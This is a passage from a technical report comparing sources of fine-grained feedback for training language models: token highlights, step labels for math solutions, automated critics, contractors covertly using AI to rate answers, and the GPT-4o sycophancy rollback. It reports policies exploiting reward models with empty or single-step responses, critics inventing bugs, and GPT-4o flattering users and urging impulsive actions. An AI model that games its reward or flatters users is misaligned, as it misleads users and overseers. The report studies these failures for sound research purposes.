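| Text2Grad, GPT-4o labels | 0.291 |

Text2Grad beats RL with a single score by 0.029 in ROUGE-L, less than half the gain claimed in the paper's text. ROUGE-L is a crude measure, since a good summary can use different words from the reference, but GPT-4, as judge, also preferred Text2Grad's summaries, by 12 points. Adding more labels could do harm. When Wang and colleagues had about 70% of tokens labelled, many labels fell on verbs and function words, and the policy was no better than with finetuning alone.

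Human feedback and GPT-4o's annotations produced almost the same score. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human annotators described one shortcoming per summary, while GPT-4o could mark four phrases and include praise. GPT-4o's annotations cost about $0.0016 per summary, and a human comment took three minutes.

The evidence from programming is firmer because tests check whether the finished code works. Text2Grad passed 66.1% of problems on average, compared with 62.5% for RL with a single score. When GPT-4o labelled the code without first writing out its reasoning, the average fell to 59.2%, so training with poor highlights can be worse than training without any. GPT-4o's prompt also included the test results and error messages, so it often only had to locate a fault that the tests had already detected.

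### Different highlights, same opinion

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight passages they liked or disliked in long answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Annotators ticked reasons for each highlight, such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better of two answers. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per answer.

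Four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa = 0.47), but their agreement on exact highlights and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this low agreement on highlights and reasons doesn't mean the annotators disagreed. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so an annotator might leave a passage unmarked and still accept a colleague's objection to it.

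In the rice answer from the start of the report, for example, one rater might highlight "× 2.5" and another "30 minutes". These highlights share no words, but both raters object to the cooking time. A third might mark neither passage and instead complain that the answer lacks advice on a larger pot. Overlap can be low even when raters draw identical boundaries around each fault. If two raters would both acknowledge the same 12 faults in an answer, but each marks five of them at random, they will have only about two in common on average.

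Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of bad annotation, but it also means that agreement can't be used to check quality in the usual way. A careless rater who highlights at random may overlap with colleagues almost as little as a careful one does, and an automatic grader's poor match with human highlights is equally hard to interpret. Step labels and rubric checks avoid much of this difficulty because every rater answers the same questions. Wu and colleagues did something similar by converting highlights into a yes-or-no label for every clause or sentence, though this lost some precision about where the fault was.

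Another option is to show people a highlight and ask whether it is justified. CH-Wang and colleagues expect that their annotators would endorse many of one another's highlights, but they didn't test this. The Text2Grad figures fit this expectation: people accepted 86% of the reward model's annotations of summaries, even though it often marked different words from GPT-4o. This is probably partly because several phrases were reasonable choices, and it may be partly because people were lenient, since a plausible highlight is easy to accept. This kind of check also doesn't reveal faults that the grader missed.

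### Revising one passage at a time

CH-Wang and colleagues used their highlights to guide rewrites instead of turning them into rewards. They gave the Llama model its own answer with one annotator's highlights and reasons, and had it fix the disliked passages one by one, from left to right. An answer with five disliked passages becomes a chain of six versions. Each version and the next form a preference pair, with the later one labelled as better. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 pairs. The two versions in each pair differ mainly in one passage, whereas the winner in an ordinary pair may be worse in several respects.

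Four people then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The model trained on single revisions had an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on ordinary preference pairs. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. A model trained only on pairs of original and fully revised answers scored 1612, so there is little evidence that the intermediate steps helped.

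The highlights took little extra time. Annotating a pair of answers in full took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for only choosing the better one. For Scheurer and colleagues' short summaries, writing a comment had taken three times as long as choosing. With long answers, raters presumably spend most of their time reading, and a rater who has read closely enough to choose already has reasons to record.

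The experiment did not include a model trained on revisions made without highlights. Scheurer and colleagues found that rewriting alone accounted for most of the improvement in their summaries, and the same could be true here. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether a language model could supply the highlights instead of people.

### Planted faults and invented ones

Researchers who put a fault into a text themselves can check comments against it without asking someone else what is wrong with the text. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged 326 short stories by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight language models from 2022 to 2024 then gave feedback on the stories, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. GPT-4 had the highest scores, but much of its advice was reasonable and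 still missed the known fault. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for whether following its suggestions would improve the story, 0.76 for whether they would fix the biggest problem, and 0.59 for whether they would repair the planted damage.

The raters often disagreed about these questions too. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with several raters and partial agreement, was 0.40 for whether the suggestions would improve the story and 0.33 for whether they would fix its biggest problem. Planting faults in a story avoids this disagreement, but the planted faults may not resemble the mistakes that writers or models make, and the story may have a worse fault that nobody planted.

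CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote comments on code. To train it, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then wrote feedback as if they had just discovered them, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found far more flaws when they could read a model's critiques.

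*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested the critics on code with naturally occurring errors. Evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also invented bugs, which could mislead a person who trusted them. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that evaluators preferred these joint critiques to those written by a person alone more than 60% of the time. In the 2025 Skywork project, a language model's notes on what a good answer would need made human preference labels more useful for training.

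Wang and colleagues argue that when comments are converted into rewards, highlighting an invented fault is worse than missing a real one, because it pushes the policy in the wrong direction, whereas a miss only leaves some tokens without a reward. This is reasonable if the misses are random, but if a grader regularly overlooks one kind of fault, the policy gets no signal to stop making it.

Human raters also miss faults. McAleese and colleagues ran their critics on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, even though the critics had trained on code and most of the tasks involved none. Scoring the critics by their agreement with those ratings would have marked them wrong for each error they found.

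## Three ways of labelling the steps of a mathematical solution

Step labels avoid much of the trouble with free highlighting. They suit mathematics well because a solution splits naturally into steps and one mistake usually invalidates what follows.

Checking only the final answer takes very little computation, but it misses wrong steps in solutions that end in the right answer. A policy rewarded only for its final answers would get full reward for these solutions. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions written by language models, in which people marked the first wrong step. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four.

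*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that another final answer is wrong adds little information. A reward model trained on final answers has to infer where each solution went wrong.

A process reward model is trained on step labels and estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. To score a whole solution, developers usually multiply these probabilities or take the lowest. If four steps get 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is about 0.15 and the minimum is 0.2, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score under either method. Developers use these scores to choose among several candidate solutions, or as rewards during RL.

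### People, continuations and a judge

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered cases such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid. Labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its approach. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. This saved work and avoided having to decide what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. To join, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and OpenAI continued to include test questions in their work.

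The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Most of the solutions were selected because they scored highly with OpenAI's latest reward model but reached a wrong answer, so each was almost certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the labelers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The finished process reward model was also tested outside its training problems, on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

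Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with a computation. Their program cuts a solution off after the step in question, has a language model finish it several times, and compares the resulting answers with the known one. It can turn the results into either of two labels:

hard label = "correct" if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise "wrong"

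soft label = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The method needs no raters, but it does need a known answer to each problem and a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations.

An LLM judge can also label the steps by reading them directly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model from their own team at Alibaba, as the judge. They prompted it to go through the solution paragraph by paragraph, redo calculations where useful, and stop at the first error. They gave the judge only the problem and the solution, so this method works even when the correct answer is unknown.

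### What a continuation measures

In one problem, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose a model writes eight continuations from the false claim. Five keep the error and reach 484, while three factor 481 into 13 × 37 and reach 40. The hard label is then "correct", and the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375.

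Neither label is right, because the step is false. A correct step could also get a soft label of 0.375 if the rest of the problem were so hard that the model failed five times out of eight. Both labels measure how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from this step. A stronger model would correct the false claim more often, so the step would get a higher score.

Adding continuations makes the hard label worse in such cases. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the chance that at least one recovers is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four continuations were 86% accurate, and accuracy fell as the number of continuations grew.

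On harder problems the labels are much less accurate. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that hard labels matched the human ones in PRM800K only 61–67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the continuations. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on software testing, reports a better result with a stricter rule that compares a step's success rate with the rate before it. Human reviewers changed only 46 of 450 labels, but they were correcting existing labels instead of starting afresh, which makes it easy to let a doubtful one stand.

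Even noisy labels can be useful in training. When Wang, Li and colleagues used their process reward model for RL, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when they used a reward model trained on final answers. A reward model trained on their labels was also better at selecting solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They caution that this doesn't settle which labels are better, because their dataset was four times larger and PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4, which wrote differently from the models they tested.

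### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on labels from each source and gave the results two tests. On ProcessBench, a process reward model has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there isn't one. Its F1 score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. This average stays close to the lower of the two. On Omni-MATH, for example, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 95.0% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 7.7. The published score is the mean of the F1 scores on the four problem sets.

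In the best-of-eight test, a policy generates eight solutions to each problem and the process reward model chooses one. The score is the percentage of chosen solutions with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of the step labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
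| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best overall results with less than a third as many samples as the judge's labels. The order depends on difficulty, though. On GSM8K, the team's own continuation labels gave the best F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. On OlympiadBench, continuation labels gave 19.4, compared with 50.7 for human labels and 39.4 for the judge's. The model trained on continuation labels passed only 41.3% of the sound solutions there, probably because continuations from a correct step often fail on problems this hard, so many correct steps are labelled "wrong". The model trained on the judge's labels was too lenient. It passed 97.1% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but found only 24.7% of the errors.

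The labels from the judge and from the continuations were for the same 860,000 responses, so those two methods can be compared fairly. The human labels were for different problems and responses. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, and OpenAI deliberately filled it with convincing wrong solutions, whereas the other set contained ordinary solutions by Qwen models. Some of the human labels' ten-point lead over the judge may therefore come from the choice of solutions rather than from human labelling.

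The judge's result also depends on which model the team used as the judge. Tested directly on ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 61.2, while o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model available at the time, scores 87.9. A model trained on o1-mini's labels might well have outperformed one trained on the human labels, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train one.

ProcessBench also has its own definition of an error, and a grader that uses a different one scores lower. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that the solution fails to justify. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Over three stages of training, the number of solutions in which LeanPRM's grader flagged an error before the reference step grew from 158 to 379. The different definitions would explain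 this, though the project hasn't tested that directly. Lean can also give wrong labels, and in one case it rejected a true statement about the factors of *x*<sup>m</sup> − *y*<sup>m</sup> because the formal version named a theorem in a form that the software library didn't accept.

### Why best-of-eight gave a different order

The four best-of-eight scores are within 1.6 points of one another, so their order means little. None is higher than the 66.2 scored by a simple vote among the eight answers.

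Zhang and colleagues also argue that best-of-eight measures the wrong skill, because it counts a pick as a success if the final answer is right, however bad the reasoning. A process reward model that detects the wrong steps in such a solution gives it a low score and may choose one with a wrong answer instead, so it can score worse than a model that misses them. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels 3.8% of the time, yet the two were only 0.6 points apart on best-of-eight.

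Several published process reward models seem to have shifted from grading steps toward grading answers. In four of them, the last step, which usually states the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. This may not matter when the scores are only used to pick a right answer from eight attempts, but it matters more when they serve as rewards, because the policy then learns from any reasoning that scores well, even if it is flawed.

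### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

The Qwen team addressed this with consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the continuations place the first error at the same step. In the example above, a judge that identified 481 as composite would mark that step as wrong, but the hard label would be "correct", so the filter would discard the solution. The two methods fail for different reasons, so they are less likely to make the same mistake than two LLM judges.

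About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained after filtering. A model trained on them did roughly as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's full set, and much better than one trained on the continuation labels. Filtering reduces the compute needed for training but not for labelling, since both methods still have to process every solution. It also isn't clear from this experiment that the continuations improve on the judge's labels, because a model trained on a random 40% of the judge's labels might have done nearly as well.

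The final model is better evidence for filtering. Zhang and colleagues labelled 3 million samples, filtered them down to 1.5 million, and used those to train a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 67.6 on best-of-eight, beating the vote among answers, and 73.5 on ProcessBench, beating the much larger judge that had helped label its data. In a later ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), it still had the best overall result, while a model trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step annotations, scored very low.

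Hard and soft continuation labels gave similar results on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and incorrect steps by giving many correct steps a value below 1. They also found that results got worse as they required more successful continuations before labelling a step correct. A stricter rule rejects more wrong steps that were followed by a lucky recovery, but it presumably also rejects more correct steps on hard problems.

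### Repairing the continuation labels

Another approach is to correct the continuation labels without a large judge. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first compared these labels with the human annotations in ProcessBench to find where they go wrong. If the model writing the continuations rarely solves a problem, the labels tend to place the error too early, because the model fails even from correct steps. When a strong model works on an easier problem, the labels tend to place the error too late, because the model repairs the first mistake and fails only after several more.

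SCAN therefore measures how often the model solves each problem from scratch and keeps mainly the problems it usually gets right. For steps close to the apparent error, it divides the soft label by this success rate and caps the result at 1. If the model solves the prime-factor problem from scratch 75% of the time, a soft label of 0.375 becomes 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, meaning the step halved the chance of success. If the model solved it only 37.5% of the time, the label would become 1, because the step would not have lowered that chance.

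On ProcessBench, this reduced the share of wrongly labelled solutions from 51.8% to 29.4% with one model writing the continuations and from 56.2% to 19.1% with another. A process reward model trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8. With 197,000 samples from three small models, it scored 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 scored by a model trained on PRM800K.

The models have similar F1 scores but make very different kinds of mistake. On OlympiadBench, the better SCAN model passed only 47.8% of sound solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels, but it found more of the errors. Used as a reward model, it would often penalize good reasoning on hard problems. SCAN's scores may also be slightly too high, because Ding and colleagues used ProcessBench both to study the labelling errors and to compare settings. SCAN also cannot correct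 one important kind of label. It assumes that every step is right when the final answer is right, because checking those solutions too would take too much computation.

Xie and colleagues deal with lucky recoveries more directly, using a small LLM judge to check whether each successful continuation corrected the step in question. Continuations that did so no longer count in the step's favour, so the three that factorised 481 would be excluded and the hard label would become "wrong". With the model they used for their training data, this raised agreement with PRM800K's human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%.

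They then train a process reward model on the corrected labels and use it to score the same steps. Where its score differs from a label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. After three rounds, some misleading labels had less effect on the model's scores. It gave the false claim about 481 a score of 35.8 out of 100, compared with 88.9 from the model trained on the original labels. It also gave 89.1 to a correct conversion between number bases that the original model had scored at 40.3.

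| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original continuation labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing lucky recoveries | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The 44.3 is probably too low, since the accuracies published alongside it imply an average of about 47. The best-of-eight scores come from a different policy and different benchmarks than the Qwen team's. A vote among the answers scored 75.8, which the repaired model only just matched. Relabelling misses mistakes that run consistently through the data, as does the RLTHF method for preference labels.

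### Training without step labels or answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither human step labels nor known answers. They start from the probabilities that a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to a plus or minus sign after each step. For a guess that the first error is at step *j*, the score is:

log *p*<sub>j</sub>(−) + the sum of log *p*<sub>t</sub>(+) over all earlier steps *t*

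If the model gives the first two steps a plus with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the third a minus with probability 0.7, the guess that the first error is in step 3 scores log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about −0.69. The guess that the first error is in step 2 scores log(0.9 × 0.2), or about −1.71, so step 3 is the better guess.

This is an ordinary LLM judge when it is used on one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues instead score about 13 solutions together, so that the guesses for earlier solutions are part of the model's input when it judges later ones. They use RL to train a process reward model to make guesses with high joint scores. The joint score also favoured giving every solution the same label, whatever its errors, so they added a penalty for this.

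The trained model beat the judge on all four ProcessBench sets, with F1 scores of 58.3 against 49.8 on GSM8K and 39.8 against 26.6 on Omni-MATH. Its average of about 48 is below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got by training on human labels, though they started from a different model. On best-of-eight it scored 60.1, and the same 14-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 60.0. This is weak evidence that the labels are equally good, because good and bad labels led to only slightly different scores on this test in the Qwen comparison.

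Gadetsky and colleagues also used each model to provide the reward in RL. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the unsupervised model averaged about 47% on three benchmarks, compared with 43% when the reward came from checking final answers. With the model trained on human labels, it reached about 46% before training collapsed. For a larger mathematics policy, training collapsed within 50 rounds with the model trained on human labels but finished normally with the unsupervised one.

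The collapses happened because the policies learned to exploit flaws in the reward models. In one run, the model trained on human labels gave high scores to empty or meaningless responses, and the policy learned to stop answering the question. PRM800K's labelers had judged steps in real attempts at a problem, so their labels gave the reward model little guidance on responses that made no attempt. The same policy eventually exploited the unsupervised model too, by writing one sensible step and then stopping. A response with a single correct step contains no wrong ones, so a grader that checks only for errors is unlikely to give it a low score. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why their unsupervised model held up better.

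## Human raters who handed their work to AI

Comparisons between human and automatic labels assume that a person made every human label. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that some contractors on OpenAI's projects had let AI do their work, and that their employers had dismissed several of them for it (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

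### What 404 Media found

Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors working on OpenAI projects, who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. In one project, which Cox described in an earlier article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers. Part of their job is to check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter the user.

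All three contractors said the rules forbid reviewers from using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. Their instructions ban GPTZero and every other AI detection tool as unreliable. Reviewers also may not use AI to write their own feedback, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many em dashes), and work finished very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue, and they may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because telling them would make AI use easier to hide.

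Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

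The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), followed a Mercor worker identified by the pseudonym Katya. She had to install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed her finished tasks. Mercor paused her first project after two days and later cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening. Training was due to start 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. Nothing suggests that Katya used AI, but such insecure work gives people a reason to hurry.

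This evidence doesn't show how much training data came from AI, nor does it show whether contractors used AI to choose the ratings or only to word their comments. Nobody gave Cox a count of dismissals, and a count would miss anyone who wasn't caught. Some dismissed contractors may not have used AI, since reviewers judge largely by style. Mercor's statement covers removing people from projects, but not what happens to the labels they have already submitted.

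Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and reported either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. This contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. A simple calculation mostly supports that. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 77% of the time. The overall figure would fall to about 74% if one rater in ten chose at random, and to about 72% if one in ten always reversed an honest choice. The better answer would still win most comparisons. The same number of labels copied from a chatbot could do more harm, because more of their errors are likely to be systematic.

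### Estimates of AI use

The first estimates come from crowd work. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. The AI-text detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from an earlier study. It classified 33–46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-generated, depending on the confidence threshold. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human, which is some evidence that it rarely mistook human writing for AI output.

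The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and estimated that about a third of summaries came from AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a second experiment, the estimate fell from 28% to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted to it.

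Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their figures probably overstate AI use in other work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran an ordinary survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group.

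In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) came closest to observing AI use directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 volunteers with their Prolific records and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to each answer. The model's judgments agreed well with a human coder's on a sample of 100 submissions (kappa = 0.76). About 68% of the volunteers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over three years. Twenty-one volunteers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

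| Source | Work and platform | Period | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries, Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries, Prolific | July 2023 | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey, Mechanical Turk | Summer 2025 | 83.7% |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey, Prolific | Summer 2025 | 8% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | All kinds of study, Prolific | December 2022 to February 2026 | 1% |

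The 1% figure could be too low, because more than three quarters of the volunteers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since all the volunteers used ChatGPT at least weekly.

None of these studies covers the professional raters who work for AI developers. Katya's first project involved writing ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, which took hours per task. This work is more like summarising an abstract than filling in a survey, so the 1% figure may understate the temptation to use AI. However, monitoring and the risk of dismissal discourage it.

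### When a human label is secretly automatic

Google's experiment suggests that AI labels don't necessarily make a worse model. But a developer who doesn't know which labels came from AI may pay human rates for them, and can't trust a test that uses them as reference labels.

Take the hypothetical grader from the start of the report, which agreed with people on 79% of responses. Suppose some of the "human" labels secretly came from that same grader. They would match it every time, so the measured agreement would be:

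agreement = share copied + (1 − share copied) × 0.79

| Human labels copied from the grader | Measured agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 79% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.58 |
| 30% | 85% | 0.67 |

If 1% of the reference labels come from AI, this barely affects how good an automatic grader looks, but at 30% a mediocre grader looks fairly good. Reference sets are often small, so the share can be high even if AI use is rare overall. If three people each label a third of the responses and one of them copies every label from an AI, a third of the set is affected.

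If a rater used a different model from the one being tested, the inflation would be smaller, but it might not disappear, because models often make similar judgements. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had people and models label the themes in 200 quotations from community conversations about COVID-19. Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 score of 0.44 against people's labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's.

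Seeing a model's suggestions also changes the labels that people choose. Schroeder and colleagues had five people label each quotation and kept the labels that at least three of them chose. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with those of people working alone, and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. The first group found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations, and the second found it in 19. Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, which is hard to rule out in such a subjective task, but the higher score still doesn't measure agreement with independent human judgement. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, when they could see its suggestions.

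The same problem can bias a comparison of human and AI labels. If some of the human labels come from AI, the two training sets become more alike, and the resulting policies are more likely to tie. This can't explain much of the tie in Google's experiment, because its human preference labels date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it could affect comparisons that use newer datasets.

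### How approval rewards flattery

People who do all the work themselves can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the cook from the rice example has decided on 30 minutes and asks ChatGPT whether that is right. One answer says that 30 minutes would ruin the rice, and another praises the cook's careful planning. The cook rates the answers before tasting the rice, so the second may well get a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on many such ratings learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with users.

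In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

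The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose training uses a weighted average of two rewards, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

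| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings get the larger weight. OpenAI didn't publish its weights or an experiment that separated the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings. OpenAI reported that memory had made flattery worse in some cases.

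The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

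The user trial was a weak check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A more flattering model could do better in the trial for the same reason it had done better in training.

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to adjust its training methods and standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery. In the later account, it said it would also change its launch process by including tests for flattery, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. It did not promise to stop using thumbs data, which it still considered often useful.

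### What checks on raters catch and miss

Developers often hide test items with known answers among a rater's ordinary work, as OpenAI did when it collected step labels. With enough test items, they can catch raters who choose at random. A rater who guesses on 20 pairs has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, but with only four pairs, the chance of getting at least three right is 31%. Someone who always picks the worse answer fails even sooner, unless they recognise the test items.

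Test items are much less useful for catching AI use, because a chatbot can often answer them. Three commercial models all passed the reading check in Xu and Malkin's survey. Yet only 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of other people. They may have used AI only for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people failed the hidden checks about equally often with and without GPT-4's suggestions, even though the suggestions changed many of their other labels. The researchers had chosen checks on which nearly everyone agreed, and suggestions probably have less influence on such clear cases.

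In double rating, two or more people label the same response, so a rater who often disagrees with the others stands out. But raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in the labelling interface, the share of those suggestions that all five people accepted rose from 8% to 38%. A project manager who didn't know about the suggestions could easily mistake this agreement for better annotation. Low agreement doesn't always mean bad work either, since experts can honestly disagree, as physicians do about medical answers.

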